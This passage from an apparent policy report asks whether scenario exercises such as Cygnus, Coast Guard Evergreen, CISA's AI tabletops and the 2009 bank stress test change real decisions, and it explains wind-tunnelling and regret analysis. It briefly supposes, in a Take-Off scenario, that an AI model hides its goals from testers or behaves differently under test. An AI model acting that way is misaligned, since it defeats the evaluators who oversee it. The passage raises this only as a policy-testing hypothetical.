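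It is hard to tell how much the scenarios contributed, since commercial spaceflight became an industry in the following years and would have pushed the centre towards partnerships anyway. The study's leader had also spent more than three decades inside NASA, and so was well placed to know what happened but less able to judge it impartially.

The defenders are right that the evidence scale doesn't count changes of mind. But an organiser who aims to change minds can measure whether they changed, as Phadnis and colleagues did with a questionnaire, and could measure again a year later. Without such measurement, the claim that an exercise changed perceptions is as unproven as the claim that it changed a budget. Influence that takes years to appear also does little to help someone who must decide this spring.

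### The 22 lessons of Exercise Cygnus

British ministers agreed on the danger of a pandemic and started a programme of work to prepare for one, but most of it was unfinished when Covid-19 arrived. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) traces the programme from the exercise that prompted it.

Exercise Cygnus took place over three days in October 2016, with more than 950 participants. It simulated four meetings of COBR, the British government's crisis committee, in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic. In the scenario, the disease affected up to half of the population and caused 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. The organisers concluded that Britain's plans, policies and capability were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. They drew 22 detailed lessons, many of them about finding extra capacity in hospitals, social care and services for handling the dead.

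In February 2017 a ministerial subcommittee of the National Security Council discussed pandemic influenza, which Theresa May, then prime minister, noted was the greatest risk the country faced. Ministers asked for work on keeping non-essential workers at home, on the different forms a pandemic could take, and on more radical ways to slow transmission. Nobody mentioned the conclusion that existing plans were insufficient, and the subcommittee never met again.

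The government set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board the next month, but the board's work plan left out all three of those requests. By August 2017 Katharine Hammond, the official in charge of civil contingencies, was warning of a lack of resources. In April 2018, after the original deadline had passed, ministers set out another 12 months of work. The board then held no meetings for a year from November 2018, while officials prepared in case the UK left the European Union without a deal. After one attempt to revive it, the board next met on 23 January 2020, the day Wuhan went into lockdown.

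In June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete across the UK. In Scotland, 8 of the 22 were incomplete when the pandemic struck.

Cygnus led to a board, a work plan and a draft pandemic bill. That puts it on the second step of the evidence scale, and almost no AI exercise has a result as good on record. Acting on all 22 of its lessons would still have left large gaps, because Cygnus started in the seventh week of a flu pandemic and so couldn't test how to stop an outbreak early. No British exercise before 2020 had practised mass testing, mass contact tracing or lockdown. The Inquiry nonetheless judges that the country would have been far better prepared if it had properly acted on its past exercises.

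Exercise Pegasus was the next large test. Over three days in September and October 2025, participants dealt with the emergence, containment and mitigation of a new enterovirus from a fictional island, according to Parallel Parliament's record of parliamentary proceedings, *Tuesday 4th November 2025* (2025). The government planned a further phase on recovery for 2026.

This time a written plan followed within five months of the exercise's third day. The UK government's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026) came out on 25 March and draws on early findings from Pegasus. HEFMA's *Future pandemic preparedness stepped up in new strategy* reports that around £1 billion of investment backs it. But the strategy also fulfils a promise the government made in response to the Inquiry, so Pegasus was not the reason for it, though it may have shaped the contents. The money came after a real pandemic,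 which is a much stronger argument for spending than a simulated one. The strategy replaces a 2011 document that officials should have updated after Cygnus, nine years before Pegasus.

The Inquiry wants governments to publish a report within three months of each exercise and an action plan, stating who will do what, within six months. The government promised the full report on Pegasus for winter 2026, more than a year after the exercise's three main days, although the later recovery phase explains some of the delay.

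### Seven causes and their early signs

The causes of inaction in these cases would have been visible well before anyone could count the lessons that had not been acted on. Organisers can look for most of these causes before an exercise starts.

| Cause | Early sign |
|---|---|
| No owner | Nobody can name the person who must answer the exercise's report, or the answer is a committee. |
| No money attached | The follow-up plan has deadlines but no budget, and its staff keep all their old duties. |
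| Wrong moment in the budget cycle | The report is due after departments have submitted their spending bids. |
| Decision-makers absent | Senior invitees send deputies, or the people who would carry out the lessons are not on the distribution list. |
| Too many futures without weights | Each team cites the scenario that supports what it already wanted. |
| Competing incentives | The first follow-up meeting gives way to something more urgent. |
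| Staff turnover | A new member of the team can't find the report of the previous exercise. |

A committee can hide the fact that nobody is responsible for the work. Two departments co-chaired the Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, which reported through two ministers to a subcommittee that had stopped meeting. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, told the Inquiry that the board's existence had reassured him. The Welsh equivalent appears to have done little because it was waiting for the UK board to update the national strategy. The European Environment Agency's reviewers found more generally that when an issue crosses several departments in a public body, the exercise often has no single client.

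Hancock also believed that the board had the resources to do its work, almost a year after Hammond had warned that it did not. Building a testing system in advance would have cost a great deal, and the Inquiry accepts that elected politicians must make such spending decisions. But it is much easier to challenge a minister who refuses to pay than a programme that slowly runs out of staff without anyone having decided that its lessons aren't worth the cost.

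The timing of Cygnus probably made the shortage worse, although the Inquiry does not list it as a cause. In November 2015, eleven months before the exercise, the Treasury had settled most departmental budgets up to 2019–20. Money for new work on pandemics therefore had to come from other work or wait for the next settlement.

The people who would have to carry out an exercise's lessons matter as well as ministers, though their absence is harder to notice. Only 8 of England and Wales's 42 local resilience forums, the partnerships that plan for emergencies in each area, took part in Cygnus. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, received the report only in 2020, after another organisation had gone to court. Yet the plan for freeing hospital beds depended on moving patients into social care, which councils are responsible for. NASA's leaders did attend in 2006, but they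 had not helped write the scenarios.

Scenarios without probabilities leave a decision-maker with conflicting advice. When Wack first tried the method at Shell's French company, he combined two uncertainties into four scenarios and got "obvious, simplistic, and conflicting strategic solutions". In a Dutch planning project described in a review for the European Environment Agency, participants held three contradictory interpretations of the scenarios' basic axes, and the project went ahead without resolving them. Research on climate scenarios cited in the review found probabilities most useful when a few numerical variables separate the scenarios and the users are numerous and diverse, and less useful when the scenarios are rich stories for a small, familiar group. The British government's AI scenarios are rich stories for numerous and diverse users, so this finding doesn't settle whether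 they should have probabilities. Using a single scenario avoids conflicting advice but can miss what actually happens. Exercise Cygnus considered only influenza, and the next pandemic was caused by a coronavirus.

Competing incentives did the most visible damage to the Cygnus programme. Leaving the European Union had a fixed date and obvious political consequences, while a pandemic had neither. At least 32 emergencies since 2009 had led the Cabinet Office to put other work aside, though this case was extreme. Oliver Dowden, a Cabinet Office minister at the time, argued that the Brexit preparations also helped with Covid-19, because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff it could redeploy. His point about staffing is fair, but those recruits did not finish the social care plans.

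Incentives can also reward running an exercise more than using its results. The Inquiry found that British governments had concentrated on running exercises and producing reports, which became an end in themselves. Chermack and colleagues describe a study of 24 large Australian companies that published climate scenarios for investors. Many treated the scenarios as a formality, and only some could identify a change in their investments, business model or risk management. Managers may also reject a scenario that contains a threat they have no workable response to. This is a particular danger for AI scenarios in countries without leading AI companies.

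Staff turnover does the most harm when nobody has written the lessons down where others can find them. During Cygnus, participants relied on their memories of the 2009 swine flu pandemic instead of consulting the plans, which works only while the same people are in their jobs. The health secretary who had received the results left office in July 2018, and the prime minister left a year later.

Removing one of these causes may not be enough. Several witnesses blamed preparations for leaving the European Union for the unfinished work on the lessons of Cygnus, but the Inquiry concluded that the readiness board would have missed its deadline even without those preparations.

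## Choosing the decision, its owner and its date

Some causes of inaction, such as a decision with no owner or a report that arrives after the budget bids, are easiest to fix before anyone writes a scenario. Organisers can list the decisions their government or company must take in the next one to two years, name the person who signs each one, and note the date after which the decision can no longer realistically change. They can then pick one or two and build the exercise around them.

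### An inventory of decisions

The date that matters is usually earlier than the public one. For example, government departments settle most of their budget requests months before the finance minister announces the budget. The entries below are typical, though the details differ between countries and companies.

| Decision | Who signs | When it becomes hard to change | Document to amend |
|---|---|---|---|
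| **Government** | | | |
| Spending review or budget request | Head of the department, then the finance minister | When the department submits its bid | The bid |
| Legislation | Minister sponsoring the bill | When ministers agree instructions for the drafters | The drafting instructions |
| Procurement | Official with authority to spend | When the tender goes out | The specification |
| Emergency plan | Minister responsible for the response | No natural date, so someone must set one | The plan and its standby contracts |
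| **AI company** | | | |
| Training run | Head of research or chief executive | When the run starts | The plan for the run |
| Release of a model | Chief executive, or whoever the safety framework names | At release, if anyone can download the model | The release approval |
| Annual research and compute allocation | Chief executive and research leaders | When managers promise chips to teams | The allocation |

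The US federal budget shows how early a decision can close. By law the president must send Congress a budget request by the first Monday in February, for a fiscal year that starts in October, and agencies prepare their parts of it during the previous summer and autumn. An exercise held in December 2026 is too late for the fiscal 2028 request, which is due on 1 February 2027. Its lessons could go into the next request, but that money would not arrive until October 2028, 22 months after the exercise. Congress can add money sooner, but organisers who need quick results should choose a decision that closes sooner, such as a procurement.

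Emergency plans, by contrast, have no deadline for revision, which is how Britain's 2011 pandemic strategy lasted until 2026. Organisers can set a date themselves, for example by getting the responsible minister to agree to sign a revised plan on a particular day.

An AI company tends to have less time to make its decisions, and some of them can't be reversed. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one that people have already downloaded. Before a training run starts, staff must choose which dangerous material to remove from the data and when to pause for tests, because changing either choice later may mean repeating expensive work. The yearly division of computing power gets less public attention than releases do, but it may matter more for safety research, since a team without chips can't run its experiments.

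Many decisions on the list do not need a scenario exercise because officials would make the same choice in every plausible future. Scenarios are most useful for decisions that are still open, are hard to reverse, and depend on which future occurs. Britain's budget for testing AI models meets all three conditions. The science secretary bids for the money and the chancellor settles the amount. If bids closed on 1 May, the exercise would have to finish by about February, because officials need time to cost its recommendations.

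### Who must attend and what they must sign

The person who signs the decision has to take part, though not necessarily in every session. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2025) say in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* that Shell's first scenarios went unused because a small group of planners in London had not involved enough top leaders. Wack thought the scenarios failed because they gave managers no way to judge the uncertainties. Both may be right, since managers who had helped write the scenarios would probably have complained about this sooner.

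Schoemaker and Phadnis also describe an American transport company where senior managers had lively discussions about electric trucks but were reluctant to present their scenarios to top executives because the scenarios felt too speculative. At a city water utility, planners wrote supply and demand scenarios that most operational managers did not know how to use. When someone proposed another exercise ten years later, few wanted to take part.

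A chemical producer, given the pseudonym Alchemy, did better by starting from one decision, its supply chain strategy for the Asia-Pacific region. Around 2011 its managers tested the existing strategy against four scenarios and prioritized initiatives that could succeed in several. By mid-2014 those initiatives had advanced smoothly, while the company was suspending the ones that suited only one scenario. The case has no similar company that worked without scenarios for comparison, but Alchemy's managers at least knew which strategy they were meant to change.

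Besides senior people, the signer needs a finance official who can say what an option costs, someone who would have to carry it out, and often a lawyer who can say whether it is allowed. The signer can set the question at the start and answer it at the end, while deputies do most of the work in between.

At the end, the signer should approve a short decision record that states the choice, what the signer would have chosen before the exercise, the cost, who will do the work, and when someone will check on it. The record should include the amended text, such as a paragraph of the budget bid or a clause of the tender. Deciding to change nothing is a legitimate result if the record gives the reason. The record also makes it much easier to judge the exercise's influence later.

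### The US Coast Guard's Long View and Evergreen

The US Coast Guard has one of the longest records of using scenarios in government. Peter Scoblic examined it in a qualitative study for his Harvard dissertation, *Learning from the Future* (2020), and in a policy report, *Strategic Foresight in U.S. Agencies*.

The first exercise, Long View, began in 1998. According to the U.S. Coast Guard (2013), its leaders worried that the service rewarded quick reactions and neglected long-term planning. Consultants at the Futures Strategy Group helped the service write five scenarios of the world in 2020. In this method, each group of leaders designs strategies for one scenario, then takes them to the other groups. The service keeps the strategies that are useful, or at least harmless, in every scenario.

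Long View's best-known strategy was maritime domain awareness, or knowing what is happening at sea by pooling information across agencies. The idea came from a national security commission, and Long View developed it for the Coast Guard two years before the attacks of 11 September 2001. But the Coast Guard put few of Long View's strategies firmly into its plans. It later blamed this mainly on Long View having no connection to budgeting, and concluded that nobody would take long-term strategy seriously unless it was "baked into" how the service planned and spent money.

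After the attacks, the Coast Guard had to meet new threats with boats and people prepared for a different job. In October 2002 it began a review of Long View. The reviewers found that several scenarios had included serious terrorist threats on American soil, though none had made a long period of terrorism its main theme. They judged that the service would have been better prepared if it had acted decisively on its strategies. This is plausible, but the Coast Guard was assessing its own project in hindsight.

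The review led to a new round in 2003, called Evergreen, which became a four-year cycle timed to each commandant's term as head of the service. Senior leaders chose five new scenarios, and workshops produced 11 strategies that held up in all of them. Progress was slow at first, and one senior officer said the service "didn't quite have the courage to follow (or believe in)" its own judgement. Then, in May 2006, the commandant issued orders that reflected several of the strategies, including one to set up a Deployable Operations Group. Much of the Coast Guard's published 2007 strategy came from Evergreen, and planners used the Evergreen strategies to test new expenditures.

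Later rounds involved more of the people who would use the results. The second round had three workshops, which divided the work by rank. Junior and mid-grade staff produced concrete actions for carrying out the 2007 strategy, and senior leaders produced 60 broad draft strategies, which the project team cut to 13. The U.S. Coast Guard lists a global version of maritime domain awareness as one of these. The third round gave decision-makers a set of needs and let specialists decide how to meet them. It also included workshops on specific matters, such as personnel policy and what change in Cuba would mean for the Coast Guard's Miami district.

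Evergreen also partly addresses staff turnover. A team of 12 to 20 people, mostly officers, enlisted members and civilian employees, helps write the scenarios and run the workshops. Members serve for at least a year and take what they have learned to their next posts.

Evergreen appears to have reached the second step of the evidence scale, since the 2007 strategy drew on it. It would reach the third if it also caused the commandant to create the new operations group. The main evidence that it did is the Coast Guard's own account, which is partly a case for continuing the programme. After the September 2001 attacks, any service guarding American ports would have wanted better information about ships anyway, and the Navy adopted maritime domain awareness too. Long View's most likely contribution was to give the Coast Guard a worked-out concept before the attacks, which may have saved it some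 time.

Scoblic, an outside researcher, found that the exercises led officials to think more about the future and influenced what they did in the present. Even sceptics inside the service saw value in the exercises, which cost little. However, he acknowledges that the return on such work is hard to measure, and a study of one organisation can't show what it would have done without scenarios.

A RAND centre that works for the Department of Homeland Security was less favourable in 2020, finding that Coast Guard planning generally lacked "obvious connections" to any systematic work on the future (quoted in Center for a New American Security, 2022). Both findings could be true, because officers can think differently after a workshop while the budget process continues as before. But the RAND finding means that, 22 years after Long View started, the service had still not fixed the problem it had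 blamed for Long View's uneven results.

Newer games come closer to real decisions. RAND's *Paratus Futurum* describes one that gave a new commandant, Linda Fagan, useful material for her strategy in 2022. The next year's players had to carry out that strategy and learned only partway through which future they were in. Using the commandant's strategy gave the exercise a clear owner, but tying it to one person was also a risk. Fagan lost her job in January 2025, well before the end of her four-year term. Evergreen continued after she left, and in August 2025 *How the Coast Guard is planning for the 2040s and beyond* (Shapiro, 2025) reported new studies on space, Antarctica, the seabed, and hostile acts short of war.

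Long View is also the best argument against starting from a list of decisions. Maritime domain awareness was probably not on anyone's list in 1998, and an exercise confined to that year's budget choices might have missed it. The Coast Guard had the idea in time but had no budget decision to attach it to. Organisers can keep part of the exercise open to decisions nobody has scheduled, and give each new one an owner and a date before people leave.

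### CISA's exercises and the AI playbook

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran two tabletop exercises on AI in 2024 that led to a published document within seven months of the first. They were part of its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, through which it works with companies and foreign partners. In the first, on 13 June, more than 50 AI experts worked through a simulated cybersecurity incident involving an AI system, according to Akin's *CISA, JCDC, Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise* (2024). CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* says the aim was to learn how AI incidents differ from conventional ones and what government and companies would need to tell each other.

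CISA used what it learned to develop a playbook, then held a second exercise to refine it. Participants included AI companies and critical infrastructure operators that were already using AI, according to Cisco's *Advancing AI Security and Contributing to CISA's JCDC AI Efforts*. Most of the exercises described so far ended with recommendations for someone else, but CISA both ran the exercise and owned the playbook, which it could publish without a new law or a larger budget.

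CISA (2025) released the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook on 14 January 2025. It explains how companies that develop, provide or use AI can share information about AI-related cyber threats and incidents with the agency and its partners. The playbook puts the exercises on the second step of the evidence scale. The causal claim is stronger than the Coast Guard's because both the agency and a participant say the exercises contributed to the playbook.

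The playbook's effect on behaviour is much less certain. All the sharing is voluntary, and CISA's announcement says the processes can help protect organisations "if adopted". CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) also offers guidance without imposing any duty. The third step would need something like a rule requiring companies to report, or staff assigned to handle the reports.

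It is unclear whether anyone still uses the playbook. It came out six days before a change of administration, and there is no public record of a company following it in a real AI incident. The lack of a record is weak evidence of disuse, because companies often share such information in confidence. CISA could settle the question by publishing the number of AI incidents reported through the playbook, without naming the companies.

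The choice of problem may have limited the exercise's usefulness. In *Thoughts*, Lucas praised how CISA ran the exercise but argued that "information sharing" was too broad a problem, since it covers many kinds of information and many pairs of organisations. Lucas wanted organisers to ask what each participant lacked and what would motivate it to share. A narrower decision might have been which facts about a stolen model a developer should report, to whom, and within how many hours.

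### A Pentagon committee and the end of Global Trends

The US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. An earlier Senate bill had proposed an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee with the same deadline.

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) makes the deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chairs. The other members include the second-in-command of each military service and the Pentagon's chief financial officer. They must:

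- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems more advanced than any that now exist, including AGI;
- analyse where AI technology is heading over several time horizons;
- assess how adversaries may develop and use AI, and prepare options to counter them;
- study how advanced AI would affect military networks and commanders;
- write a strategy for adopting AI that keeps appropriate human control and estimates the money, staff and infrastructure required.

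The committee must meet at least every three months and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part of the report. The committee ends on 31 December 2027. On paper, it has most of what other exercises lacked: a deadline, a member who controls money, and owners named by office, so their successors inherit the job.

The committee's main weakness is that Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) warn in *The NDAA* that such committees sometimes do more to send a signal to Congress than to produce serious work. They think busy members may delegate to subordinates with less power, who would write an adequate report and put off the difficult disagreements. Depending on when it started, the committee might meet only three or four times before the report is due.

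As of 30 June 2026, according to Basumallik and colleagues, no public document showed whether the Pentagon had set up the committee on time or whether the committee had met. That still seems true in early December. The Pentagon has no duty to announce either step, so the lack of a public record doesn't prove that it missed the deadline. Congress can ask, and Senator Jim Banks did on 3 March. In a letter published in his office's *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), he requested a staff briefing within 60 days and wrote that the committee's assessments should directly inform the Pentagon's investments.

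The report is due one day before the president's budget request for fiscal 2028, so it can influence that request only if members act on their findings before they publish them. The first request it could shape in the normal way is the one for fiscal 2029, which the Pentagon will prepare during 2027. The committee will still exist then, but the law requires nothing of it after January except quarterly meetings. Congress could make the committee more useful by requiring a second report in the summer of 2027, with a cost estimate for each recommendation.

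While Congress was considering this committee, the intelligence agencies lost an older central source of long-range thinking, the National Intelligence Council's Strategic Futures Group. The group's main job was to write *Global Trends*, a public report on the world's long-term future published every four years. On 20 August 2025 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2025) announced a reorganisation that abolished the group. Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025) reported that the office had shrunk from nearly 2,000 staff in February to about 1,500, and would shrink further to about 1,300.

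In a fact sheet explaining its decision, ODNI accused the group of neglecting its purpose and pushing a partisan agenda. It also said the draft of the 2025 report broke professional standards and ran counter to the president's national security priorities. According to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*, former officials said the report's treatment of climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels. Saving money was probably not the main motive, since the fact sheet estimates savings for several other units but not for this one.

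The group was easy to close partly because few decisions depended on it. Scoblic had already found that *Global Trends* had little direct impact on policy, though he considered it a rare example of real foresight in the foreign policy agencies. No particular official will miss a report addressed to the whole government. Evergreen serves the head of one service and was still publishing that month, though its subjects were also less politically sensitive.

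A legal mandate might have made the group harder to abolish but would not have guaranteed its survival. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which Congress had mandated, also closed in 2025, according to the ODNI fact sheet. Scoblic argues that the president's support matters more than how an office is set up, and he proposed a foresight board reporting to the president's staff.

In October 2026 Donald Trump named four officials to lead a Super Intelligence Force. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) describes it as having no statutory authority. Later that month, *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the White House's AI task force had adopted its charter. A future president could dissolve a body with no legal mandate at will. The Pentagon's committee is safer from dissolution until the end of 2027, and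 the report due on 31 January should show whether its members have done the work.

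## Testing policies against several scenarios

Wind-tunnelling means testing a budget, law or plan against several scenarios to find out where it fails. The name comes from aircraft design, where engineers test a model in a stream of air before anyone builds the plane. Policy teams can test against scenarios in a two-hour workshop or with thousands of computer simulations. American bank regulators go further, with a rule that uses a bank's results in a simulated recession to set how much capital it must hold.

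### Wind-tunnelling in a workshop

The Government Office for Science describes a workshop for up to 16 people. A facilitator spends about 20 minutes introducing the scenarios and 10 introducing the policy options. Participants then split into one group per scenario and spend an hour imagining that their scenario has come true. Each group marks each option as robust, redundant or needing modification. In the last half-hour, everyone puts the marks into a table with options down the side and scenarios across the top. An option that works in every scenario can go ahead, and one that works in none goes back for revision. One that works in only some can become a contingency plan.

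The office's worksheet for facilitators, *Policy Stress-testing* (2024), repeats the rule that groups must not change the scenario to suit the policy. People will be tempted to do so because they are usually testing policies they are responsible for. New Zealand's DPMC warns of confirmation bias, and the British manual warns of groupthink and defensiveness about favoured options. An easy precaution is to include someone in every group who would prefer a different policy.

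"Redundant" is also ambiguous. It could mean that a policy isn't needed in that future or that it fails there, and these call for opposite responses. The office's blank table, *Policy Stress-testing (Windtunnelling)* (2024), uses "will not work" instead, which is clearer but leaves no way to mark a policy as unnecessary. Teams would do better to use both labels.

The workshop has no separate step for listing the policy's assumptions. Adding one at the start would be worthwhile, because a policy usually fails in a scenario where one of its assumptions is false. For example, a hypothetical policy might require AI companies to give a government testing institute 30 days' access to each new model before release. This policy assumes that the government can compel the companies whose models matter, that the danger starts at release, that 30 days is long enough, and that a model behaves the same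 way in tests as in use.

In Slow Burn, these assumptions more or less hold. In Open Frontier, the government can't compel most developers who publish downloadable models. In Transformation Economy, one of the few dominant companies might keep a model out of the country to avoid the wait. In Take-Off, a company may use a model for its own research for months before releasing it, and the model may hide its goals from the testers.

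The team could extend the policy to models that companies use only internally, and add tests of downloadable models after publication. It should then retest the new version against all five scenarios, because an amendment that helps in one can do harm in another. Testing every downloadable model would take many more staff, who would have little to do in Slow Burn. The Government Office for Science calls a single workshop "a rough and ready process" and expects complex policies to need several rounds.

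### How the choice of scenarios can settle the result

Marks such as "robust" and "modify" don't show which option to choose when every option fails in at least one scenario. Teams can instead score the options in each scenario and calculate each option's regret, which is the gap between its score and the best score in that scenario.

In this invented example, a government is choosing between a small unit that monitors AI, a standing institute that tests models, and a full licensing system for AI developers. A workshop has scored each option out of 10 in each scenario. The regrets are in brackets.

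| Option | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small monitoring unit | 9 (0) | 5 (1) | 6 (1) | 5 (1) | 1 (7) | 7 |
| Standing testing institute | 6 (3) | 6 (0) | 7 (0) | 6 (0) | 5 (3) | 3 |
| Full licensing | 2 (7) | 3 (3) | 4 (3) | 6 (0) | 8 (0) | 7 |

In Take-Off, for instance, licensing scores 8 and the monitoring unit scores 1, so the monitoring unit's regret is 7. A cautious team picks the option with the smallest maximum regret, a rule called minimax regret. Here that is the institute, although it isn't the best option in either Slow Burn or Take-Off.

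Suppose a senior official calls Take-Off science fiction, and the team drops it. The maximum regrets become 1 for the monitoring unit, 3 for the institute and 7 for licensing. The monitoring unit now wins, although the team hasn't changed any scores or learned anything new about the options. If the team had dropped Slow Burn instead, licensing would have tied with the institute at 3.

The result is much less sensitive to errors in the scores than to the choice of scenarios. Moving any one of the 15 scores by two points leaves the institute in front. A team could therefore argue over whether an option deserves a 5 or a 6 when the choice of scenarios has already decided the winner. This matters in practice because the British government's five scenarios are a small sample of the possible combinations. Teams can reduce the problem by fixing the set of scenarios before anyone proposes options,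 and by reporting how the result changes when they leave out each scenario in turn.

Minimax regret also ignores how likely each scenario is, so Take-Off has the same influence whether its chance is 1% or 50%. Dropping Take-Off amounts to putting its chance at zero. A team can instead work out how likely Take-Off would have to be to change the choice. If the other four scenarios are equally likely, the institute has the highest average score until the chance of Take-Off reaches about 45%, after which licensing does. A minister who puts the chance at 10% and a colleague who puts it at 40% can therefore agree on the institute without settling that difference.

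A harder problem is that a point may not mean the same thing in every scenario. Losing a point in Slow Burn might mean some wasted money, while losing one in Take-Off might mean many deaths, yet both count equally in the scoring. This mismatch is more likely when separate groups score separate scenarios. Before the groups split up, the team can at least agree on how much harm and cost a 2 and an 8 represent.

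### Searching thousands of futures

Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and his RAND colleagues Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set out in 2003, reduces the influence of whoever picks the scenarios. Analysts start with a plan and use a computer to search for futures in which it fails, so the scenarios come at the end of the analysis.

Suppose analysts are evaluating a plan to give a testing institute a fixed staff of 200. (These numbers are also invented.) They need a simulation that estimates how many risky models the institute would fail to test in time under any given set of assumptions. They then choose a range for each uncertain assumption, such as 5 to 60 developers, 2 to 20 weeks per test, and 3 to 18 months to recruit a tester. The computer draws 10,000 combinations from these ranges and simulates the plan under each one.

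Suppose the plan misses its target in 2,000 of the 10,000 futures. A search algorithm looks for a short description that most of these failures share, such as "more than 25 developers, and tests that take longer than eight weeks". If 1,800 futures fit the description and the plan fails in 1,500 of them, the description covers 75% of the failures, and the plan fails in 83% of the futures that fit. Analysts want both figures to be high, but a broader description that covers more of the failures also includes more futures in which the plan works.

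The description is effectively a new scenario, and the team knows it matters because the plan fails in it. They amend the plan, perhaps by adding a contract for outside testers, and test it against all 10,000 futures again. They then compare the versions by regret and ask decision-makers whether the conditions that cause failure are likely enough to justify the extra cost. Lempert and his colleagues wanted people to be able to agree on a plan even when they disagree about the future.

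Water managers have used the method most visibly. In a 2012 US Bureau of Reclamation study of the Colorado River, analysts tested the existing way of running the river against thousands of possible futures. They found that Lake Mead, the river's largest reservoir, was at risk mainly when lower average flows coincided with a long drought, which gave managers specific conditions to watch for.

The search can only find failures that the simulation allows for. If nobody includes the possibility that models behave differently during tests, no number of runs will reveal that failure. The analysts also choose the ranges, which is a subtler way of choosing scenarios. A river can be simulated from long flow records and well-understood physics, but no comparable simulation connects an AI policy to its effects on society. For now, the method suits narrow questions that a spreadsheet could handle, such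 as whether an institute of a given size could keep up with the number of new models.

### Writing out one future in detail

*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, from the AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*, recommends testing a proposal in a single, very detailed future. It asks anyone with an AI policy to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. The writer must keep asking what happens next, and whether each government and company is acting in its own best interests. A writer who can't produce such a story should take that as a serious warning.

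Several familiar proposals do badly in these tests. If AI takes over most office work, a government might offer to retrain the people it replaces, as governments have done with earlier technologies. The scenario's writer then has to say which jobs those people move into, and how long those jobs last once automated researchers have solved robotics. "Beat China to AGI" has a similar problem, because its supporters rarely say what the winner would do with a year's lead.

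The most useful example comes from the team's own scenario about what governments should do, in which the United States and China agreed to pause development before either had an AI that could outperform the best human programmers. While writing it, the team realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology for verifying that the other side had stopped, and that much of this technology did not exist. They added an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" earlier in the story, named after the American programme that sped up Covid-19 vaccines. The realisation also changed the policies they wanted governments to pursue now.

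The exercise is on the second step of the evidence scale because the writers changed a written plan and explained why. But the plan was their own, and they can't fund a verification programme.

A proposal that passes the test may still be bad. The team compares its test to asking a construction firm for a blueprint. Providing one doesn't win the firm the contract, but it helps weed out unrealistic bids. The team acknowledges that people who write a detailed story tend to find it more likely afterwards. One reader objected in a comment that governments often don't act in their national interest, citing Donald Trump's tariffs. The team holds that a scenario can include irrational choices as long as the writer explains them.

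Testing a policy against only one scenario can also make it look less useful than it is. In *AI 2027*, the leading company, OpenBrain, has an AI that makes its research 50 times faster, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. OpenBrain doesn't know whether its AI shares its goals, but stopping would give up its lead. The team argues that a law making AI developers liable for harm would make little difference at that point. If the main danger were instead criminals misusing AI over several years, courts would have time to act and the law could help a lot. The team accepts this limitation and says scrutiny works best for grand plans. For a smaller policy, it suggests finding a scenario where the policy matters and then asking how likely that scenario is.

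The US-China pause is also the most concrete published case from 2025 and 2026 in which either kind of testing changed an AI policy. The Government Office for Science has said that departments stress-tested policies against its AI scenarios, but its statement does not show which options failed. CFG's list of policies meant to suit every AI future is the sort of result wind-tunnelling should produce, but a list of only the policies that passed gives little idea of how demanding the test was. Publishing the options that failed as well would make such a list more convincing.

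### The 2009 bank stress test

Banking has the strongest record of turning scenarios into decisions. In early 2009, investors did not know how much large American banks would lose on mortgages, and many banks could not raise capital. The Federal Reserve and other supervisors tested the 19 largest, which together held two-thirds of the banking system's assets.

Supervisors used two scenarios for the next two years. The baseline followed the consensus forecast for the economy, and the "more adverse" scenario was a deeper and longer recession. Supervisors asked each bank to estimate its losses in both, and supplied a range of loss rates for each type of loan. In the adverse scenario, they expected banks to lose 18% to 20% on credit cards. A bank could use a different rate if it had evidence for it, and supervisors checked the estimates against their own benchmarks.

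Supervisors then asked how much capital each bank would need right away to meet two minimum capital ratios at the end of 2010 if the adverse scenario came true. The ratio that was stricter in practice required common equity (essentially shareholders' money) to be at least 4% of assets weighted by risk.

*The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (Federal Reserve, 2009) published the results bank by bank on 7 May, breaking with the usual secrecy of bank examinations. Losses at the 19 banks could reach $600 billion over two years, including 9.1% of all loans, a higher rate than in the worst years of the 1930s. Ten of the banks needed more common equity. Their combined shortfall was $185 billion as of the end of 2008, but asset sales, other changes to their capital and better-than-expected revenue had already covered $110 billion, leaving about $75 billion. The ten had 30 days to write a plan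 and six months to carry it out.

Michael Barr (2025) writes in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* that nine of the ten banks raised private money by the deadline. Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, worked at the Treasury during the test. The test reached the third step of the evidence scale when supervisors gave each bank an amount to raise and a deadline, and the fourth when banks met those requirements.

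The fifth step is less certain. Bank shares recovered after the results came out, and the cost of insuring against a large bank's default fell back to its level before the worst of the crisis. But the government was also guaranteeing bank debt, and the Treasury had promised capital to any bank that couldn't find it elsewhere. Barr thinks this backstop played a big role in the test's success. Investors could believe a harsh result because they knew that no bank would collapse just because it couldn't sell its shares. Revealing a shortfall with no money available to fill it might have made the panic worse.

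### From a modelled loss to a capital requirement

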